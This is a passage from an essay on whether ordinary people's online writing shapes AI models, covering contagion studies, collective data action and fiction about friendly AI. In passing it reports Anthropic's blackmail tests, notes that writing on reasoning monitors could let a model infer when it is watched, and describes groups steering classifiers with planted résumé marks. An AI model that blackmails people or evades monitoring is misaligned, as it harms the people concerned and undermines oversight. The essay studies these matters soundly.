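The most detailed evidence concerns trolling. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) paid 667 people in the United States to take a quiz and then comment on an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton. Some got an easy quiz, and others got a nearly impossible one that put them in a bad mood. Some then saw three abusive comments already under the article, and others saw three mild ones. Two judges, who didn't know which group a post came from, counted it as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke an angry response.

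After the easy quiz, 35% of posts were trolling when the first comments were mild and 47% when they were abusive. After the hard quiz, the figures were 49% and 68%.

These results give a rough value of r. The researchers ran 32 discussions with about 25 posts each. After the easy quiz, an extra 12 percentage points comes to three more trolling posts per discussion, or one for each abusive comment the researchers had planted. Each planted comment therefore accounts for two trolling posts, including itself, which corresponds to r = 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.6 after the hard quiz.

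But everyone had to post at least one comment, so nobody could leave in disgust, as people do on real sites. The result also depends on the size of the discussion, since with more participants, more people would have read the planted comments. Every discussion began with some comments, so the mild ones may account for part of the difference by setting a good example.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed 16.5 million posts on CNN.com. They compared threads under the same article and found that users flagged 9.6% of later posts as abusive if the opening post was flagged and 5.9% if it wasn't. The difference is 0.37 extra flagged posts per ten replies, or an r of about 0.27. This comparison wasn't randomized, and an abusive opening post may attract people who were already inclined to be abusive.

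Little of the effect lasted after people left the thread. Among users with no earlier flagged posts, those who had posted in a thread where someone else was abusive had a 2.2% chance of writing a flagged post in their next discussion, compared with 1.7% for others. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) cites a similar limit on how much a new setting changes behavior, in that members of Reddit's "manosphere" forums keep their distinctive writing style even in unrelated forums.

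### Changing what people see

Researchers can also estimate r by changing how much abuse appears in people's feeds. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on an Indian social network that replaced some users' personalized feeds with randomly chosen posts. People who had been seeing a lot of toxic content saw less, and people who had been seeing little saw more. The study divides the percentage change in toxic posts shared by the percentage change in toxic posts viewed. The result was 0.08 for the 20% of users who had previously seen the least toxic content and 0.69 for the 20% who had seen the most.

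These ratios can stand in for r under some simplifying assumptions. If users share 1,000 toxic posts a month and one more raises everyone's exposure by 0.1%, a ratio of 0.08 means sharing rises by 0.008%, or 0.08 posts. However, the random feed changed many things besides the amount of abuse, so people may have shared less because the feed bored them. Sharing also mostly passes on an existing post, and developers discard most copies.

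Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether people's own writing changes when they see less toxic content. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and users' own posts became less toxic. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) calls toxicity contagious based on this result. But *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, in which filtering did not change users' behaviour.

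The best-known experiment of this kind tested whether moods spread. For a week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) hid between 10% and 90% of either the negative or the positive posts from the feeds of some of the 689,003 Facebook users they studied. Hiding negative posts reduced the share of negative words in people's own updates by 0.07 percentage points, from about 1.6%, and hiding positive posts reduced the share of positive words by 0.1 points. If about half of the relevant posts were hidden on average, the result for negative words implies an r of roughly 0.09, though people could still see the hidden posts elsewhere on the site. The journal that published the study later expressed concern that users may not have given proper informed consent (Verma, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*).

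A second Facebook study that Kramer worked on, *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), gives a far higher figure. It used rain as a natural experiment. On rainy days, people in American cities wrote about 1.2% more negative posts. The researchers looked at these people's friends in cities where it wasn't raining, and estimated that each extra negative post led friends to write 1.29 more. For positive posts, the estimate was 1.75.

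If those figures applied at every step, one gloomy post would lead to more and more gloomy posts without end. As this doesn't happen, either the effect weakens after the first step or the method overstates it. The method assumes that rain in New York affects someone in Chicago only through what their New York friends post, but a storm that cancels flights could upset people in both cities.

The table compares the estimates for abusive and negative behaviour.

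| Evidence | What spread | Rough value of r | Total for each original act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, experiment | Trolling | 0.5 to 0.6 | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues, ten replies on CNN.com | Abusive posts | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* | Shares of toxic posts | 0.08 to 0.69 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Kramer and colleagues | Negative words | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| Coviello and colleagues | Negative posts | 1.29 | No finite total |

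Apart from the rain study, these results are consistent with an r of about 0.1 to 0.7. At those values, one abusive post would lead to a total of one to three, including itself, and none of the experiments supports a multiplier of ten. The Nextdoor trials suggest that the total is sometimes close to one.

Much of the abuse that one post provokes also never reaches a corpus. Moderators at CNN.com deleted 79% of the posts that users flagged, so a later crawl would have missed most of them.

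### Whether good behaviour spreads too

Gawdat's and De Kai's arguments depend on kindness spreading, but the evidence for that is weaker. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), Donati and Song varied the comments under a racial justice organization's Facebook posts, which reached about a million people. Opposing comments increased reactions, further comments and link clicks by 15% to 43% compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect.

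A hostile comment may generate more text than a friendly one, and a courteous reply may even reduce the total by settling a quarrel and ending the thread. *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, a 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Ada Palmer, points out that flame wars leave a permanent record, while people often make up in conversations that nobody writes down. But Kramer and colleagues found that people wrote about 3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts from them, so seeing positive posts seems to encourage people to write.

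Approval spreads more easily than disapproval. For *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site an early upvote or downvote. The upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, according to Taylor's *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013). The downvote had no lasting effect on average, because some users responded with upvotes while others added downvotes. Developers have used Reddit scores to choose examples of good text for training data, so an early upvote for a patient explanation may improve its chance of being chosen by more than a single point would. But the experiment measured how people vote, not whether they write more patiently afterwards.

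Stating a norm openly can work if the right person does it. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, Matias (2019) tested this with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum that then had 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days, his software pinned the forum's rules to the top of some of the 2,190 discussions in the study. Moderators didn't know which discussions had the rules when they decided what to remove.

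In his summary of the study, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias reports that posting the rules increased newcomers' comments by 70% and raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would comply by eight percentage points. Moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments in the previous month. If the same rate applied in discussions without the rules, 48 of every 100 newcomer comments would have stayed up. For every 100 comments in those discussions, newcomers would have written 170 in similar discussions with the rules, and about 95 would have stayed up and 75 would have been removed.

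The rules may therefore have nearly doubled the amount of acceptable text from newcomers while giving moderators more to delete. Matias can't tell whether the rules changed how people behaved or who chose to comment. Either way, a moderator who pins the rules has far more influence than a visitor who follows them.

Gentler prompts have had mixed results. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), encouraging people to be curious made their posts slightly less toxic but made no significant difference to their comments, where they were responding to one another. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven types of message on 4,081 people before they used an imitation news feed. Some messages described how other people behave, and some appealed to empathy or reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged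 with harmful content.

### How long a rebuke lasts

Someone who sees abuse can also object to it. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) studied 242 Twitter users who had aimed a racial slur at another user and who were, as far as he could tell, white men. He left some alone and sent the rest a message from an account he controlled, reminding them that such language hurts real people. The account appeared to belong to a white man or a black man, and had either at least 500 followers or almost none.

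Only the white man with many followers made a significant difference. In the first week, the 50 men he rebuked used the slur on average 0.26 fewer times a day than those who received no message. The daily reduction was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months Munger could no longer detect it. Munger estimates that the 50 men used the slur 186 fewer times in total over the month, or nearly four fewer uses per rebuke.

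That is a large effect for one short message, but most people can't expect it. The other three kinds of account had no significant effect overall. Among men who showed their name or face, a rebuke from the black man with few followers was followed by more slurs. Munger counted accounts that disappeared as having stopped using slurs, though a more cautious assumption reduced his estimates only slightly.

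He had planned to test whether the rebukes also changed how the men's contacts behaved, but found it technically unworkable. That test would have measured the next step in the chain, and any large multiplier depends on that step. Effects that fade within weeks make a long chain less likely, because each person has to set an example for someone else before returning to old habits. Posts written before the effect fades can still enter a training corpus.

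Over longer periods, broader forces may matter more than individual examples. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) analysed nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia. Before 2013, users of both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. The study doesn't identify the cause, but a few people's conduct is unlikely to explain why two such different sites changed direction together.

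### When people learn to write from chatbots

People may also copy chatbots, so a manner that one model learned from the public could return to the public and then enter the next model's training data. Schneier and Palmer expect this to happen. They compare people who read a lot of chatbot prose to a child who picks up speech patterns from a new companion. A commenter on Schneier on Security replies that people could just as easily become less like chatbots, as teenagers invent slang their parents can't follow.

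The essay's evidence is indirect, because neither study it cites measures whether people take up chatbots' vocabulary. One, from the University of Coruña, found that machine-generated language has a narrower vocabulary than human speech. In the other, from 2022, children in homes with voice assistants such as Alexa became curt with people. They picked up the habit by giving a machine orders, not by imitating its answers.

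Counting how often new articles use a word that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", wouldn't settle whether people have picked up the word, because a chatbot may have written the articles. Recordings of unscripted speech would be better evidence, especially if they showed use of the word growing more among regular chatbot users than among people who avoid chatbots.

If people do imitate chatbots, less of the human writing in new training data will be independent of chatbots. If chatbots wrote half of new articles, which is close to Graphite's estimate, and the people who wrote the other half took a tenth of their manner from chatbots, only 45% of the manner in new articles would come from people. The one-tenth figure is invented, and a real corpus would also include text written before chatbots existed.

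This return path has its own multiplier. On the same figures, chatbots would shape 55% of the new text. Suppose a corpus contained only this new text, and a tenth of any difference in its manners survived post-training. Each model would then pass on 0.55 × 0.1, or 5.5%, of the difference to the next corpus. Over many generations of models, the total would be only about 1.06 times the original effect. The manner people learned from chatbots would mostly be the one developers had chosen.

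### A chain that nobody has followed

No known study follows one person's example through a community's norms to a model's behaviour. The experiments on people go only as far as measuring what they posted, shared or voted for, and the experiments on models start with existing text.

These studies' results can't simply be multiplied together, because they measure different things. Munger counted slurs, users of CNN.com flagged abusive posts, and Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between two answers. Nobody knows how large a drop in flagged posts would make an AI assistant noticeably more patient.

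Researchers could connect the two halves by sending courteous volunteers into randomly chosen forums for six months. They would then delete everything the volunteers wrote and train one copy of a model on the remaining text and another on text from forums without volunteers. Any difference in how the two copies treated people would have to come from the volunteers' effect on everyone else. To learn about one person's example, though, they would have to send a single volunteer to each forum, and the effect might then be too small to detect.

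## Deciding what to write and how to behave

Nobody has traced one person's example through to a model, so anyone who takes the public-example hypothesis seriously has to act without that evidence. They can still compare what each option would require of them with what it might achieve, and ask how they could tell if it weren't working.

### Options for one person

Writing more in public makes most sense for someone who knows something that few others have written down. Gwern suggests first asking whether the text would be useful for a language model to learn, and whether you would still write it now if you knew that a model could write it in four years. The dishwasher repair would clearly be useful to learn, but a general essay on kindness may not be worth writing if a model could soon write it. The main drawback is the time required, which for the ten-year blogger would be about 3,650 hours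 at an hour a day. If later models can't answer questions about the blog's facts with search off, they probably haven't learned those facts from it. One blog's effect on the models' values would be too small for its author to detect.

Giving reasons as well as verdicts takes only a sentence or two. "Skip the extended warranty" is more useful with the repair bills that led to the advice. Anthropic found that ethical explanations taught Claude much better than examples of good behaviour alone, but it used a concentrated set of examples, so scattered posts may not have the same advantage. Human readers benefit either way, because they can check the reasoning. A model that repeated the advice where the reason no longer applied, for example by warning someone off a free warranty, would suggest that it had learned the verdict without the reason.

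A free licence, such as those from Creative Commons, lets anyone copy a text, usually on condition that they credit the author. Some corpora include only text with a licence like this, so adding one can make a blog eligible for them. It makes no difference to developers who train on any public page. The drawbacks are that companies can often profit from the work without paying, and the author can't take the permission back from people who already have copies. If the blog is still missing from openly licensed corpora after a year or two, the licence probably hasn't helped.

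Wikipedia already has a free licence, and developers often give it extra weight in training. A correction to its article on dishwashers may therefore influence a model more than the same words on a blog, and people will read it too. But Wikipedia requires neutral wording and published sources, so contributors can't use it to promote their opinions or describe a repair nobody else has reported. Other editors may also rewrite or remove the correction, and the page's history will record any changes.

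People can also withdraw their data by blocking crawlers, deleting old posts or opting out of training on their chats. This is a poor protest for one person, because removing one blog would change a model as little as adding one. It makes more sense as a way to protect privacy, though it doesn't remove copies that companies already have. A blogger can tell that a block has failed if the crawler keeps fetching pages, or if a phrase published after the block turns up in a later public corpus.

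Someone who already behaves decently and has no rare knowledge to pass on can reasonably change nothing. They give up whatever influence they might have had, but for common manners that influence is probably tiny. This choice would seem wrong if an experiment like the one with rewritten forum threads showed that a small amount of courtesy had a large effect on the finished assistant.

### Does a tiny influence count like a vote?

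In an interview quoted by The American Scholar, Gwern says that by writing "you are voting on the future of the shoggoth". The shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories whose name has become slang for a powerful, inscrutable AI. One could defend the comparison to voting by arguing that even a tiny influence matters if it reaches enough people.

The ten-year blogger's writing would make up about one part in 3.1 million of Llama 3's training text. If it made up the same share of ChatGPT's, its effect across ChatGPT's weekly users would be

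1.2 billion ÷ 3.1 million ≈ 390

That is as if about 400 people used a chatbot that had learned everything from this one blog. We can call them whole users.

This total means little unless the small effects add up. Suppose the blog raises the chance of a patient answer by one in 3.1 million. If each user has ten one-question conversations a week, about 3,900 people a week would get a patient answer instead of an impatient one. But if the blog instead made every answer imperceptibly more patient, it isn't clear that anyone would benefit.

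Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a small shift in probabilities would change a few answers rather than slightly improve them all. If a chatbot always chose the likeliest word, the blog would matter only where two words were almost tied, but there it would change the answer for everyone who asked that question. This is similar to voting, where one vote nearly always changes nothing but very occasionally decides an election.

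The effect of someone's writing also has to survive post-training. Suppose a patient blogger makes the base model slightly more patient. If the developer keeps training until the assistant reaches a set standard of patience, the model may just get there sooner. The blogger would then have no effect on the chatbot's users, however many there were. A writer also can't be sure whether a good example will help or harm, since training on bad examples sometimes led to a better finished assistant.

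Even if the effects add up, less generous assumptions quickly reduce the total. With a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4's and one text in ten surviving the filters, the total falls from 400 whole users to 18. If a tenth of the effect survived post-training, which is an invented figure, fewer than two users would remain, or about 18 conversations a week. A blog with three human readers a day would have slightly more effect, if reading a post counts as much as a conversation. Human readers can also reply, share the post or correct it.

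The comparison may favour AI on a neglected subject, where one blog can be a large part of the evidence. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he would consider a post good work if GPT referred the next thousand people interested in its topic to it. He expects posts to be useful in this way for only a few years, until AIs can review the evidence as well as he can. He also imagines an AI that settles some moral questions by polling everyone, living and dead, but doubts that a writing career would cast a vote better than a short list of moral opinions.

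### Acting together

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, calculated how large a group has to be to change what a company's program learns from its users. In their main example, a platform for freelancers uses a program to tag résumés with skills. Members of the group put the same unusual mark in their résumés and pair it with the skill they want the program to associate with it. If the company uses the most accurate possible classifier for the data it receives, then

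success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

where α is the group's share of the résumés and ξ is the share of everyone else's that already carry the mark. Δ measures how far those existing résumés favour a different skill tag, from 0 to 1. The group succeeds when its own examples of the mark outweigh the existing ones.

If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 carries the mark and Δ is 1, the worst case, a group with 0.1% of the résumés is guaranteed a success rate of at least 1 − 999 × 0.0001, or about 90%. If one ordinary résumé in 100 carries the mark, the group needs about 9% of the résumés for the same guarantee.

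Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés, training a small language model more than 2,000 times. Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success. When the group could change the résumés but not the skill tags, it needed a few hundred.

Courtesy is much harder for a group to change because it has no rare mark. Suppose half of all forum threads contain a confused question (ξ = 0.5) and existing replies favour curtness over patience by 20 percentage points (Δ = 0.2). The group would have to supply half of all the data to guarantee a 90% success rate. A smaller group could still shift a language model's probabilities, because the formula gives only a minimum success rate and applies to programs that choose a single label.

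Groups can also interfere with one another. In one experiment from *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that succeeded almost every time on its own succeeded only about 25% of the time once a second group was active. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues note in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) that real movements usually consist of several groups with different sizes and strategies. People who all want kinder AI could therefore weaken one another's efforts if they don't coordinate.

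Privacy protection can also make it harder for a group to change what a model learns. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found this effect with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much each example can change the parameters and adds random noise. One of its settings, ε, caps the influence of any one person's data. When ε is 0.1, adding or removing that person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. To some extent, people have to choose between protecting their data and using it to influence a model.

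People can also withhold data together, in a data strike. Hardt and colleagues cite work by Vincent and colleagues on strikes and on "data leverage", which also includes redirecting or manipulating the data people contribute. A strike should work best when the strikers know something that few others have written down. If a model's accuracy on a fact grows with the logarithm of the number of mentions, as in the experiment with invented facts, removing nine tenths of the mentions lowers accuracy about 22 times as much as removing one tenth. The regular contributors to a specialist forum might be able to withhold that large a share.

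Such a strike would be difficult to organize, because people who kept posting would share in any concessions the strikers won. Companies could also keep using the posts they had already copied. If the next model performed as well on the forum's subject as the last one, the strike would have put no pressure on the developer.

### Five thousand novels about friendly AI

A few people with a language model can produce as much text as a large group. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook guessed that training data contains about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 700 million of them. He calculated that doubling the other 300 million words would cost about $7,000, since a model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars.

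The idea started as a joke in AI Futures Project's sceptical article on self-fulfilling misalignment, which Alexander helped to write. The article suggested that if the theory were true, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve the problem. Silverbook took this seriously, and Alexander's grants programme gave him $5,000 towards it, according to the announcement quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025). Silverbook also had doubts, and wrote that any plan that relied on the internet being nice was "already doomed".

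His project, Hyperstition, produced 5,000 novels. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook explains that models were bad at ending stories, so he gave them outlines of existing plots to follow and added a supportive AI character. He also made the novels available to researchers who train models, instead of waiting for crawlers to find them. Tice and colleagues thank him for stories they used in part of their midtraining experiments.

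Text given to trainers like this can make up a much larger share of the training data than text posted online. Tice and colleagues used about 880 million tokens of rewritten classics. If someone posted that much online and all of it passed the filters, it would make up about one part in 36,000 of DeepSeek-V4's corpus. In a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, the size Tice and colleagues used, it would make up about one part in 57.

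Second, trainers can compare the resulting model with one trained without the text, so the writer finds out whether the text worked. The rewritten classics, for example, helped far less than the targeted documents.

Silverbook then generated 40,000 shorter stories about angelic beings who always help humanity. Each being has a placeholder name, XXF, which trainers can replace with a symbol of their choice. Geodesic Research, the group that ran Tice and colleagues' study, trained a model on about half a billion tokens of these stories and told the model in its prompt that it was one of these beings.

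Silverbook reports in *Special Persona Training* that the result was mildly positive, though he gives no figures. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories, and he became more pessimistic about using fiction to shape an AI's character. He suspects that the stories would need to be more repetitive to work well for training, though they are already too repetitive for people to enjoy. If so, a novelist might have to choose between influencing AI and appealing to human readers.

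### Should people write less about dangerous AI?

People could write fewer frightening stories instead of adding hopeful ones. Alex Turner, whose essay raised the worry, doubted that such self-censorship would help. But the idea can discourage criticism. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing "doomerism" in a January 2026 essay as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The post argues that treating pessimism as self-fulfilling "pressures people to shut up" and holds critics of AI companies responsible for the companies' products. A commenter thinks the post reads too much into three passing mentions in Amodei's 22,000-word essay.

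Keeping quiet probably has only a tiny benefit, since even ten years of daily blogging about AI came to about 0.0015 percentage points in the earlier estimate. Silence could also do harm, because public warnings help people find faults and press companies to fix them. Anthropic's 2025 report on blackmail itself describes misbehaving AI, and the company used the tests behind it to improve Claude's training.

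Developers can also remove such text themselves, and several commenters on the LessWrong post agree that this is the companies' job. When Tice and colleagues used a crude filter to remove most writing about AI from a model's training data, the model lost little general ability. It averaged 48% on seven tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

Deciding what to remove is harder. The LessWrong post weakly favours leaving out stories about psychotic AIs such as Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films, but keeping arguments that an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek power. A capable model could work this out itself or learn it from the history of conquest, and it might find the missing texts online later.

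Tice and colleagues suggest that developers add good examples, put existing discussions of misaligned AI in a new context, and remove only selected material. That material could include detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use it to infer when someone is watching.

Published tests need similar care, because a model that has read about a test may recognize it. Kutasov and colleagues ran their blackmail experiments on models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the scenario. Researchers who publish a test can include a "canary", a unique string of characters that developers can search for to exclude the page from training data. People can then discuss the test freely while it stays out of training, as long as developers check for the string and anyone who copies the test copies the string too.

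### Ethical objections

Alexander is uneasy about passing on his values. He distinguishes basic principles, such as freedom and fairness, from the personal values people build on them. An AI that asks people about their values would presumably have the basic principles already, so his writing wouldn't need to supply them. The personal values are, by definition, ones he shouldn't impose on anyone else. He wonders whether he should claim a vote if everyone in the year 3000 wants to abolish love, and how far his "dead hand" should reach into his descendants' lives.

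One reply is that later generations will inherit values from someone, and people who stay silent leave the choice to companies and more determined writers. This is a good defence of explaining your values, the reasons for them and the objections to them, but a weaker defence of publishing thousands of novels to outweigh everyone who disagrees.

Privacy is a more practical concern. Gwern warns that public writing exposes people to "truesight", a model's ability to work out who wrote something, but still calls the drawbacks of writing "trifling". They are much more serious for someone hiding from an abusive former partner, or for the friends and children who appear in someone else's posts, than for an essayist who has published under one name for years. The American Scholar adds that anyone who wants future AIs to forget them would have to stop writing altogether. The writer and the people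 they write about bear the risk, while any benefit to future AI is spread across millions of users.

Writing for machines can also make a text worse for people. The American Scholar reports that public relations experts advise clients to use clear structure and plenty of headings, which makes their writing more like ChatGPT's. According to the article, Tyler Cowen thinks writers can leave out background that AIs already have, though this would probably make the text harder for people to understand.

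Good manners can become a performance too, if someone is patient on a public forum but rude in private messages that no crawler can reach. Even then, the person who asked a question on the forum gets a helpful answer. The article's author, Dan Kagan-Kans, says the thought of a future AI reader makes him work with more urgency and choose more lasting themes, though he admits he may be rationalizing.

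The last objection is that the comparison with parenting blames the wrong people. The review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* argues that parents control a child's early environment, while users have no such control over an AI. It also criticizes De Kai for asking the least of the people closest to the problem. De Kai suggests that readers form groups like parent-teacher associations to influence tech companies. Ten months after his book came out, the web address it gave for getting involved led only to a subscription page for his newsletter.

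Anthropic's own account of the blackmail supports this criticism. In a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said its earlier post-training had neither worsened the behaviour nor reduced it.

In De Kai's defence, people can behave well online and also demand more of the companies, but their time is limited. When a developer asks the public what rules its chatbot should follow, as Anthropic and OpenAI have each done with about 1,000 people, an hour spent answering probably has more influence than an hour spent posting courteous comments.
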